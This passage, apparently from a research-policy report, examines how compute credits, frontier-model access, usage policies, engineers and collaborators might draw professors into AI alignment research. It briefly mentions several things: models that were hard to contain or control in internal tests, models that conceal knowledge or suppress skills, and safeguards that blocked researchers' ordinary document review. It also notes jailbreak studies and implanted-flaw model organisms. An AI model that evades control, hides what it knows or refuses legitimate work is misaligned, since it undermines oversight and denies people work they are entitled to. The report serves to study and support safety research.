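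The funder's definition of the topic also affects how closely credits can steer research. CAIS lists methods for detecting Android malware and a dataset of insecure source code among the projects supported by the cluster. Both are useful for computer security but have little to do with making AI systems act as people intend. A funder can also attach conditions to cash, through an approved budget, milestones and reports, as the Alignment Project does with its mixed packages. No known study has compared what researchers worked on after receiving credits with what they worked on after receiving the same amount in cash.

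### Compute offers for alignment and safety researchers

The CAIS cluster is the clearest example of compute reserved for AI safety research, a field that includes alignment. CAIS names 16 professors among the people it has supported, including nine assistant professors and four full professors. If those 16 shared the cluster's 256 A100 chips equally, each would have 16 chips, or about 140,000 GPU-hours a year if the chips ran continuously. A project leader can add four collaborators without further approval, and a team of five would have about 28,000 GPU-hours per person each year. The real shares must be smaller, because the list covers only some of the users.

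CAIS lists about 50 pieces of research that used the cluster. One showed how to bypass GPT-4's safeguards automatically. Another broadly assessed the trustworthiness of GPT models and won an outstanding paper award at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. These results are impressive, but it is unclear from the list how many of the projects would have found compute elsewhere.

The cluster is also hard to get into. On its application form, CAIS describes the service as "primarily for professors" because capacity is limited. CAIS has restricted new outside applications to people who already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so newcomers can get the compute only in addition to a cash grant.

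Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, to support safety research on open-weight models. Several of the suggested topics are central to alignment, such as why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general, and when models learn to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The company invites people "working on a safety project that could be accelerated" by more credits. That wording suits researchers who have already chosen the topic, so the offer is better designed to enable alignment research than to draw people away from other work.

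The non-profit Foresight Institute avoids some of the problems of credits in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme by letting applicants request cash, office space, compute or any combination. Typical grants are between $30,000 and $100,000. But the institute strongly favours people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. A professor who teaches in another city would find that difficult, though she could visit for short periods of concentrated work. The programme also covers much more than alignment, including nanotechnology and brain emulation.

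NAIRR is larger and less specialised. According to CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, its machines together had about as much computing capacity as 5,000 H100s, and projects had access to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one machine in a cluster and may hold several GPUs). Its priorities include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, as well as many uses of AI in other sciences. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one project that will let researchers explore how large language models process information internally, and another that tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code.

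An academic can apply to NAIRR with a proposal of no more than three pages. This is attractive when NSF funds only 19% of the grant proposals it receives, down from 26% a year earlier, as Allen and Taufer report. But a NAIRR award can't replace a grant. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the programme doesn't fund the research itself and expects applicants to have some funding already. Brandt would still need other money to pay the student who runs the experiments.

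Dahan and colleagues say that applicants get a decision within three months, wait another one to three weeks for access to the system, and must finish using the resources within 12 months. In January 2026, the cloud services from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause". *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre that will run a single national portal and provide training and support for users.

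### Amazon's credits as a rival offer

Amazon's $110 million Trainium programme is large enough to compete with all of these for a professor's attention. The University of Manitoba's *Build on Trainium* gives two ranges for requests under one of its calls, up to $50,000 and up to $250,000 "and beyond". Amazon's main condition concerns the chip, since it wants academics to write and share software for Trainium, which could help it compete with NVIDIA. Academics can do this while studying many subjects.

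Amazon Science's *34 Amazon Research Awards Build on Trainium recipients announced* includes awards from a 2025 call on responsible AI that had "AI safety and alignment" as one of its five priority topics. But the two Trainium calls that the University of Washington lists for spring 2026 were about writing efficient low-level code for the chip and speeding up the later stages of training. Brandt's work on compression could plausibly fit either call.

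Saadia Gabriel, an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received $250,000 of Trainium credits for research on AI that works in many languages, particularly African ones. She told the Daily Bruin (*UCLA researcher awarded $250,000 grant to increase AI accessibility*, 2026) that this was more computing power than her earlier grants had provided. She added that she was "all industry funded at the moment" and that this was becoming typical in computer science as restrictions on federal funding increased. An offer to support alignment research would now have to appeal to someone who already has a great deal of compute for a subject she chose herself, though we can't tell from her case how she would have responded to such an offer.

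Brandt's decision shows how a rival offer weakens a conditional one. Suppose $50,000 of credits is worth $40,000 to her, but a second $50,000 is worth only $15,000 because her small group can run only so many experiments. By changing topic, she would lose the equivalent of $25,000 in time and unfinished papers. If an alignment funder makes the only offer, she accepts, because the credits are worth more to her than she would lose. If Amazon has already given her $50,000 of credits for compression, the same alignment offer adds only $15,000, which is less than she would lose, so she declines.

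The effect is weaker if the rival credits are awkward to use. A lab that moves to Trainium has to learn Amazon's software tools, though AWS says they work with PyTorch and JAX, two standard machine learning libraries. The effect is also limited because the awards are competitive and many professors will never receive one. For those who do, Amazon's credits can make a conditional offer redundant as well as less tempting. A professor who already wants to study alignment can propose it to Amazon when a call allows, and if she wins, a separate alignment programme offering the same compute adds little.

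## Access to frontier models and the conditions attached

A professor with plenty of compute may still be unable to study a particular model, because the company that built it controls outsiders' access to it. Anyone with a credit card can query most released frontier models, but examining a model's internals or testing it before release requires the company's permission. Researchers can buy compute from many firms, but they depend on the model's developer for this access, which gives the developer some influence over them.

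### What each level of access allows

A chat subscription lets a person type questions and read the answers, while an API lets a program send thousands of prompts and record the responses. Some APIs also report output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before choosing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities show how close the model came to answering differently.

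Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Someone with the full weights, meaning all the trained parameters, can run the model on her own machines and change any part of the network. She can also read every activation, which is a number the network computes internally while it processes a prompt.

Suppose Brandt studies how to detect when a model conceals what it knows. The table shows how much progress she could make on that and related questions with each level of access.

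| Level of access | A question she can study | A question that stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat subscription | Will the model deny knowing something it revealed a moment earlier? | How often does it do so in 10,000 conversations? |
| API queries | Does it behave differently when a prompt looks like a test? | How close did it come to another answer? |
| Output probabilities | Did a false answer only narrowly beat the true one? | Would more training bring out a skill the model seems to lack? |
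| Fine-tuning | Does training on one harmful task cause bad behaviour elsewhere? | Which internal changes cause that behaviour? |
| Internal activations | Does the model's internal state contain a fact it denies knowing? | Does the denial stop if she edits the parameters behind it? |
| Full weights | Does editing those parameters stop the denial? | Which training documents taught the model to deny the fact? |
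| Unreleased models | Do tests that caught earlier models still work on the newest one? | If she can only send queries, why do the tests fail? |

Companies can combine these levels in other ways. They might let an outsider query an unreleased model without seeing its internals. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher could switch off part of a model without seeing the values stored there. Even the full weights don't reveal the training data, so answering the last question about the denial also requires the developer's records.

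*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries to audit an AI system, that is, to check it for risks in a structured way. Queries can prove that a system has a fault by drawing out a bad answer, but they can't rule faults out, because nobody can try every prompt.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might test whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. If she can only query the model, she is limited to comparing its answers. Access to activations also lets her train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program fails, she has better evidence that the model will not pander in this way, since it seems to keep no usable record of the user's politics.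 The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the program may be too weak to find the record. They acknowledge that methods of this kind are imperfect.

Researchers also cannot tell from queries alone which part of a product produced an answer. When a commercial system refuses a request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked it. The difference matters for alignment research because Brandt cannot judge from a working filter whether the model behind it is trustworthy.

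Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about queries. They argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because it shows how the actual system would behave in use, works for any type of model, and is less risky than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible for most purposes. Brandt can use queries to measure how often a model misbehaves, but she needs access to its internals to find out why, or to argue with any confidence that it has no hidden problem.

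### What outside researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety from 2020 to April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from company researchers, 26 studied only models that the researchers could access internally. Of the 18 academic papers, 10 used only open-weight models, 5 used only an API and 1 relied on internal access. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability (the study of how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model.

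These counts show what researchers did with the access they had, which is only a rough guide to what they wanted. They probably also overstate industry's share, because the sample started from papers by five AI companies and research organisations and added work that cited them. The interviews give more direct evidence. Seven people, all based mainly in academia, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. One said that their lab might have done "entire projects" with access, but had settled on others to avoid the limits. Another said that it was impossible to study how models respond to fine-tuning without a practical way to fine-tune one.

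These few researchers say that a missing input changed what they worked on, and they were already doing relevant AI research. Their accounts support the scarcity premise for people in or near the field, but don't show that better access would bring in someone like Brandt, who works on something else.

Some of what the interviewees wanted would cost a company very little. Eight of the 12 complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. One published explanation of a model's behaviour failed because its author wrongly assumed that the developer had trained the model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers also need continued access to the same model, because they can't repeat an experiment on one that the company has withdrawn. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep older versions available for research. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down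 another set of older models, according to its *Deprecations* page.

By mid-2026 some outside researchers had begun to complain that model safeguards interfered with their work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post about the gap between company insiders and everyone else, predicted that safeguards would not hinder outsiders much, since its author had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals. Several then did so in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Another, who did strategy research, said that Anthropic's Fable model had blocked ordinary document review. A few comments can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that researchers who pay for a model may still be unable to use it for their work.

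### What money can buy

As with compute, a funder can give a researcher cash to buy as much API use as she needs. API credits have the same advantages and drawbacks as cloud computing credits. Deeper levels of access are different because, for most frontier models, they have no listed price.

Fine-tuning falls in between, and it is becoming harder to buy. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. It will stop accepting them from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. After that, researchers will not be able to fine-tune OpenAI's models through this service, whatever their budget.

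Access before release is the scarcest kind. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* states that the company reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". *Model access for third-parties* states that by late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public "at any price" and to almost all outside safety groups. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

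If that happens, outsiders will have no access to the models that most need outside study. A company could then offer a professor access that no university, charity or government grant could buy for her. A raise of $100,000 would pay for a lot of API use, but it wouldn't buy Brandt an hour with an unreleased model. The usual way to get that access is to take a job at the company. This makes access a strong recruiting tool, but it also complicates any comparison with pay, since taking the job changes the researcher's salary too.

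How much access to a frontier model attracts a researcher depends on what she wants the model for. A commenter on the forum post distinguished between using an AI system to speed up one's own work and studying the system itself. Scientists in almost any field might want the strongest model as a tool, including as an agent that carries out parts of a project. They could use it on any subject, so giving it to them does little to steer them towards alignment. Access to a model's internals has far fewer uses outside the study of AI, so it is harder to divert to other work than GPUs are. However, it will appeal mainly to people who already want to study AI.

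A funder who wants to redirect Brandt faces this difficulty. Early use of a powerful model might tempt her, but she could apply it to compression. The right to examine that model's activations would keep her closer to alignment, but she may not want to examine them. No known study has measured how many established researchers would change topic for either kind of access.

### How far open-weight models remove the scarcity

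An open-weight model gives a researcher every level of access in the table except those that require the developer's records or an unreleased model. These models are at most about a year behind the frontier, which is close enough for many alignment questions. If Brandt develops a method for detecting concealed knowledge, she can test it on several open-weight models, and other scientists can repeat the test.

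Open models limited researchers more in 2023. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted to study how models keep track of what a variable such as *x* stands for. GPT-4 did this easily but the large open models struggled, so the researcher doubted that it was worth studying the internals of a model that could hardly do the task. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so many of those obstacles have probably gone, although the newest abilities still appear first in closed models.

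Results can also carry over from open models to closed ones. Casper, Kolt and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the commercial products. Reassuring results are riskier to carry over. If a method finds no concealed knowledge in an open model, that is weak evidence about another company's closed model, which was trained differently.

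Open weights give researchers access to a model, but they still need enough compute to use it, and the largest models won't fit on Brandt's four GPUs. One of the 2023 interviewees could not use the largest open models either, because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service removes much of that difficulty. One of the safety projects the company suggests would use fine-tuning to test whether a model lacks a harmful skill or has only learned to suppress it.

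That leaves three needs that open weights cannot meet. Some researchers want to study behaviour that only the newest models show. Others want to know whether a particular product that millions of people already use is safe. Those who want to trace a behaviour to its origin in training need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

### API credits for safety research

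OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of API credits, which are valid for 12 months and can be used on any of the company's public models. Its areas of interest include alignment, interpretability, fairness and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and is especially interested in people with little money or institutional support.

OpenAI reviews applications to its Researcher Access Program four times a year. According to the program's FAQ, successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies in early April, just after the March review, might start work in late July. Recipients cannot extend the credits or take them to a new university, but they can apply again.

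Anthropic also normally gives $1,000 in credits through its External Researcher Access Program, and larger grants are rare. The credits cover the standard models but not fine-tuning. Anthropic limits the program to safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to people it turns down.

What $1,000 buys depends on the model and the experiment. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. Brandt gives it 500 scenarios 20 times each, and in each of the 10,000 conversations it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The reading costs $60 and the writing $150, so she could run the whole experiment four times and have $160 left.

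Now suppose she wants to see how the model behaves while working as an agent on a long software task. In each run it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, which costs 90 cents. The same 10,000 runs would cost $9,000, nine times her grant. She could afford 1,111 of them, about two per scenario. Those might reveal a common failure, but she would probably miss one that occurs once in a few thousand runs, and some of the behaviour that worries alignment researchers most may be that rare.

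A grant of $1,000 in credits can make a first paper possible for a doctoral student with no budget, but it is a small convenience for an established professor. Brandt earns about that much in a day of paid summer research, so if the application took her a day, she would have done about as well to work that day and buy the credits. Neither programme looks designed to change the direction of a career, and the thousands of applications Anthropic receives are better evidence of demand for free credits than of scientists moving into alignment. Anthropic does not say how many come from professors, or what applicants would have done without the credits.

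### Free ChatGPT for academics

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger offer that has no connection with alignment. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers would give 100,000 researchers free use of the company's most advanced public models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that each researcher would get a year of access roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription and could invite four colleagues. At that price, five seats for a year would cost $12,000.

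OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reported more than 13,000 applications by 10 August, enough to fill up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI allocated the first 10,000 seats by lottery.

In November OpenAI raised its target to as many as 200,000 people. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants, this time for the first eligible researchers to apply. The new grants are less generous. Each covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, and provides ChatGPT Plus, which has lower usage limits than the Pro subscription in the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), the company says Plus would have been enough for most people in the pilot and lets it reach more teams. About 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by then.

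Under the current terms, applicants must be research faculty or postdocs with a relevant publication in the past three years. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists seven eligible fields, including biology, physics and computer science. Brandt could apply as a compression specialist and continue the same work. OpenAI told Axios that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention".

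The programme sets no conditions on research topic, so it cannot redirect anyone that way. Like Amazon's credits, it can weaken other offers, because a professor who already has a free chat subscription gains nothing from another in an alignment funder's package. The two programmes that pay for API use are affected less, because controlled experiments are slow and awkward to run through a chat window.

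The programme also does little for people who study AI itself. Axios observed that it leaves out their central request, access to model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict access to weights to help prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. Scientists can use a model as a research assistant in this way without asking whether it is trustworthy.

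### Usage policies and suspended accounts

Alignment researchers sometimes have to provoke the behaviour they want to prevent. They may try to jailbreak a model (get round its safeguards) or ask it to help with a simulated crime. The AI company's monitoring software can misclassify these tests as real misuse.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 23 researchers, reports that the leading companies' terms prohibited much of this testing and allowed them to close researchers' accounts or sue them. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system could reproduce copyrighted images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans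 on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

The paper also describes less visible effects. Researchers may choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, or share a finding only with close colleagues. People with contacts at a company seemed to get into its access programmes more easily. These observations come from informal discussions, and Longpre and colleagues say the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone whom the rules deterred from doing the research at all. The discussions show that these problems occurred, but not how often.

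"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, would restore any it had wrongly suspended, and would offer independent review of research proposals and an open appeals process. One objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. The paper's answer is that the legal protection would depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it.

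Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps others run reward schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard set of protections for AI research. Adoption is voluntary, but firms that adopt them promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research.

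Researchers in these access programmes can still have their accounts suspended. OpenAI tells grant recipients that its usage policies still bind them and that they can appeal if it suspends them by mistake. Anthropic's access programme gives no exemption from its usage policies, but the company may grant one to a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee, if that employee starts an internal approval process. It directs people who study jailbreaks to a separate reward scheme. The requirement for an existing collaborator fits the complaint that access depends on knowing someone at the company.

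Anthropic also advises a research programme with many members to share one account, and it acts when an organisation's rate of violations passes a threshold. Suppose Brandt's two doctoral students share an account, one to test jailbreaks and the other to measure how well the model summarises papers. If the first student's prompts trigger a suspension, the second may lose access too. That risk alone might lead a careful professor to steer her students away from jailbreak research.

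Paying for API use doesn't solve this, because the same policies apply to ordinary customers. If Brandt gets cash from a charity instead of credits from a company, she is free of the company's choice of topics, but the company can suspend her account just as easily.

### Publication terms

Professors build their careers on publishing, so restrictions on what they may disclose can hurt them more than restrictions on their research. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic asks researchers to give it notice before revealing a security flaw to anyone else. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Such delays are normal in computer security, and Longpre and colleagues accepted a usual limit of 90 days in their own proposal. A 90-day wait might make Brandt miss one conference, but she could still publish her result afterward.

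Agreements about special access can be more restrictive, and outsiders often cannot easily judge them. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, was asked whether METR could use Fable without certain safeguards. The researcher could not say, and explained that what METR may disclose depends on its agreement with the company. METR's published evaluations state which version of a model it tested, and the researcher said that METR keeps editorial control.

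Other commenters disagreed about whether this discretion was wise. One thought that secrecy made companies more willing to give access, because fewer other groups would then ask for it. Another objected that safety organisations should not protect companies from requests that are so easy to refuse. The first commenter may well be right about how companies behave. But if so, the researchers with the best access have a reason not to complain publicly about its limits, and the rest of the field knows less about what they were able to test.

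### Whether company support shapes research

A company can influence academic research without suspending anyone or censoring a paper. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding can help a company appear socially responsible, influence universities, affect the questions scientists ask, and find academics receptive to its views.

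A company can shift the balance of published research by choosing whom to support, even if no researcher changes their mind or hides a result. Imagine 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, 50 of them critical of AI companies and 50 sympathetic. If a company gives 20 of the sympathetic researchers better access to its models, and this doubles their output, the number of sympathetic papers rises from 50 to 70, and their share of the total from 50% to 58%.

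The objection applies especially to alignment, because the companies that decide which safety problems to support are also the subject of the research. Anthropic gives credits for work on topics it considers important. Its staff may be very good judges of importance, since they know the models better than anyone outside, but they might undervalue a study of whether the company's own safety claims are true. Any offer strong enough to draw a professor into alignment could also draw her towards the questions the company prefers.

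The size of the risk depends on how hard the support is to replace. Nobody is likely to abandon a critical paper over $1,000 in credits. A research group whose whole programme depends on seeing unreleased models is far more exposed, because no other supplier can replace that access. The strongest inducements therefore also create the most dependence. Some academics will refuse them for that reason, and those who refuse may be the most inclined to check a company's claims.

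### Ways to give access without control

A company can let someone else choose the recipients, as OpenAI did with its gift to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. This stops the donor from picking its friends, but the donor still decides whether to give again. If the gift pays for use of the donor's own models, the donor's usage policies continue to apply unless it waives them.

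Longpre and colleagues suggested going further by letting universities, non-profits or the US government's NAIRR programme approve researchers for access to company models. Each intermediary would have its own API keys and would be responsible for any misuse the company traced to those keys. Meta had already used a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan to let outsiders study data from its social networks. An intermediary could approve a project that might embarrass the company. However, the company would still choose its partners, and could accept only a few or exclude the most critical.

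Companies also need some assurance that deeper access will not leak their models. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe several ways to provide it. A special API could let researchers run almost any analysis on a model's internals without being able to copy its parameters. Researchers could also develop tests on a mock version of the model, then have the company run them on the real one. For unrestricted access, they might have to work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. These methods address the concern about leaks, though designing an API that is both flexible and secure was still an unsolved research problem in 2024. They do little to make researchers independent of the company, since it would own the API and the room.

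A legal right to access would do more, because it wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* pointed out that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators are supposed to receive model versions with minimal safeguards. But this covers only evaluators, and a professor with her own research question may not count as one.

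Open weights give researchers the most complete independence now available. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them on their own machines, where no company could close their accounts. Even these models came with conditions, such as a clause in the Llama 2 licence that ended a user's rights if she used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. That clause hardly matters for most alignment research, and a downloaded model doesn't change or disappear halfway through a project. Brandt could study concealed knowledge for years without asking any company's permission, provided that someone paid for the extra GPUs and her question didn't concern a model whose weights a company still kept private.

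## Data, engineering help and collaborators

Even with an open-weight model and enough GPUs to study concealed knowledge, Brandt would lack test data, an engineer who has run large models before, and a colleague who knows which approaches have already failed. A higher salary would not provide any of these. A cash grant could in principle pay for an engineer, but money is less effective at getting an expert interested in her project.

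### Datasets, tools and deliberately flawed models

A preference dataset contains pairs of answers from a model and records which answer in each pair a person preferred. Developers use these datasets to train models to behave as people want, and collecting them takes a lot of labour. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat models, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). If each comparison took two minutes, one person would need about 23 years of full-time work to make them. In 2022 Anthropic released a set of about 170,000 comparisons, which would take nearly three years at the same speed.

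In 2023 a team at Stanford tested a new method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), partly on the data Anthropic had released. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict people's ratings, whereas DPO directly adjusts the language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The method spread widely. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce power seeking in a small model, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The Stanford researchers already studied closely related problems, though, so the dataset probably enabled their project without changing what they worked on.

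Public benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule, save a lab the work of designing its own. MASK measures deception, and HarmBench measures how easily people can jailbreak a model. Brandt could run both on an open-weight model before and after compressing it, to see whether compression weakens its safeguards. The project would use what she already knows, and a student might finish it on her four GPUs in a few weeks. Without the benchmarks, the student would first have to write hundreds of harmful requests, decide how to grade the replies, and persuade reviewers that the grades were valid.

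A free benchmark can also mislead a newcomer who relies on it too heavily. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests, so they used three to five benchmarks for each problem.

Two tools released through Anthropic's fellowship programme could each save a small lab months of programming. The first is an interpretability tool that draws a partial map of the internal steps by which a model reached an answer, and lets a user change one of those steps to see whether the answer changes. The second, Petri, puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and scores the result.

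Deliberately flawed test models, or "model organisms", would help Brandt measure how well her detector works. If it flags an ordinary model for concealing something, she can't easily check whether it is right. But if another team trained a model to keep one word secret and published the weights along with the word, she could count how often her detector finds it. Implanting flaws also makes causes easier to isolate. In one of Anthropic's examples, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference too. This happened only when both had started from the same base model. However, an implanted flaw may be easier to detect than one that developed by accident, so a detector that works on test models could still fail on a commercial one.

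Sharing a dataset with another thousand labs costs almost nothing, so data is much cheaper to offer than GPUs. But a funder can't attach conditions to something anyone may download, so data steers researchers only by making some questions easier to answer than others. Test models with implanted secrets, for example, would be of little use to Brandt in her compression work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page offers outside researchers a dataset on how people use Claude. A university could hardly collect this data itself, but it is more useful to social scientists than to people who want to change how models behave.

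There is little evidence about how many established academics these releases have attracted. Anthropic says its mapping software has let researchers trace the inner workings of supported models, but does not report how many people use it or what fields they came from. Chen and colleagues' use of Petri is weak evidence of independent uptake. Two of the three authors list a university affiliation or address, but the first author was an Anthropic fellow and Anthropic supported the work.

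### What a lab cannot do without engineers

A large experiment involves a lot of work that nobody will publish. Someone has to split the model across several GPUs, save its state so that a crashed run can restart, and build a sealed environment where an AI agent can misbehave without harming anything. Doctoral students can learn to do this work, but it may take months of their research time, and they take the knowledge with them when they graduate. This may explain why about half of the CSET respondents would have spent a larger budget on people first.

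Universities struggle to hire experienced AI engineers because companies pay much more. Anthropic offers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year on a short residency open to staff-level engineers, a senior rank. Brandt's university pays her far less and is unlikely to pay someone in her lab $350,000. Even one day a week at that rate would cost $70,000 a year, leaving only $30,000 of the foundation's $100,000 package for GPUs and API credits. A less senior engineer would be cheaper and might be good enough. Still, a funder can avoid the university's pay scale by employing the engineer itself instead of giving Brandt a cash grant.

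One day a week for two years comes to about 104 days, or five months of full-time work. Brandt would probably get more from five consecutive months at the start, when the lab has to set up its software, followed by occasional advice.

Labs can also share the engineering. In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to a team led by Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for studying the internals of large open-weight models. Its engineers load a model onto a cluster and keep it running. A researcher writes a short program on her own computer that specifies which activations to read or change. The service runs the program inside the hosted model and sends back the results. Dozens of labs can therefore use one copy of a model too large for any of their own machines, and none of them has to learn how to distribute it over many chips.

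This would make it much easier for Brandt to study a very large model. She could look for traces of concealed knowledge in its activations without owning more GPUs. But the service can host only models whose weights are available, and it works better for experiments that inspect or edit a model than for those that retrain it many times. It also wouldn't help her decide whether her experiment is worth running.

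Few programmes seem to lend engineers to professors specifically for alignment research. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, comes closest with a residency it launched in 2026. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* promises residents technical assistance and research management, but a professor has to join the programme to get them. The supercomputing staff at Pittsburgh who work with NAIRR projects are available to scientists in many fields. Outside AI safety, the philanthropy Schmidt Futures announced $40 million in 2022 for centres at four universities that would employ professional software engineers to help scientists. An alignment funder could copy that arrangement, perhaps with a team of five engineers who each spend a few months in one lab before moving to the next.

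### Extra hands and intellectual partners

An engineer or research assistant gives Brandt more working hours, while an intellectual partner may contribute few hours but change how everyone else spends theirs.

Suppose Brandt trains a small program to recognise, from a model's activations, when the model is concealing a fact. The program scores 95%, and her student spends four months improving it. Then a reviewer points out that every prompt in which the model concealed something also contained a request for secrecy. The program had learned to recognise the request. Someone who had worked on such detectors for years might have spotted this in the first meeting, whereas a second student would only have sped up the work.

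Researchers seldom publish failed projects, so much of this knowledge never appears in journals. A partner can also help choose a question that is small enough to answer but still matters for safety, which is difficult for someone who has read the papers but not worked in the field. An expert co-author also makes a first paper more credible to people who have never heard of Brandt, although a full professor needs this less than a student does.

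MATS gives unusual weight to such needs. Its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists the hurdles it expects experienced people to face when they move into AI safety: too little time to learn the field's context, no visible record of work in it, and too few people to think with. It advises applicants whose main hurdle is "funding and/or compute" to consider a grant instead. MATS promotes its residency by pointing to its community, so it has a reason to emphasise these hurdles. But it has worked with more than 630 researchers, and its advice fits the pattern that contented professors do not feel short of GPUs.

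### The evidence from star scientists

Nobody has run an experiment that gives some professors an alignment partner and others none, but economists have studied how scientists, mostly in biology and medicine, are affected when they suddenly lose or gain an eminent colleague. Their results help separate the value of a partner's ideas from the value of the partner's labor or connections.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 leading life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at age 67 or younger. Collaborations usually begin and end for reasons connected with the research, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, but an unexpected death ends one for an unrelated reason. The study followed 5,267 pairs, each made up of one of these scientists and a co-author on a medical school faculty, and compared the co-authors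 with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died.

Azoulay and colleagues found that co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% after a star's death, with papers in frequently cited journals counted more heavily. An 8% fall would take someone from 25 papers over five years to the equivalent of 23. The decline became statistically clear after three or four years, and they found no sign of recovery.

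Azoulay and colleagues concluded that what co-authors lost was mostly the star's ideas. If the stars had mainly contributed labour or technical skill to joint projects, their closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered far more than occasional ones. They did lose somewhat more, but the differences were small and could have been due to chance. Papers written without the star also declined. Access to money doesn't seem to explain the loss either, because co-authors fared no worse if the star had recently sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications or had been especially well funded. They did fare worse if other scientists had cited the star heavily, and the quarter of co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2%.

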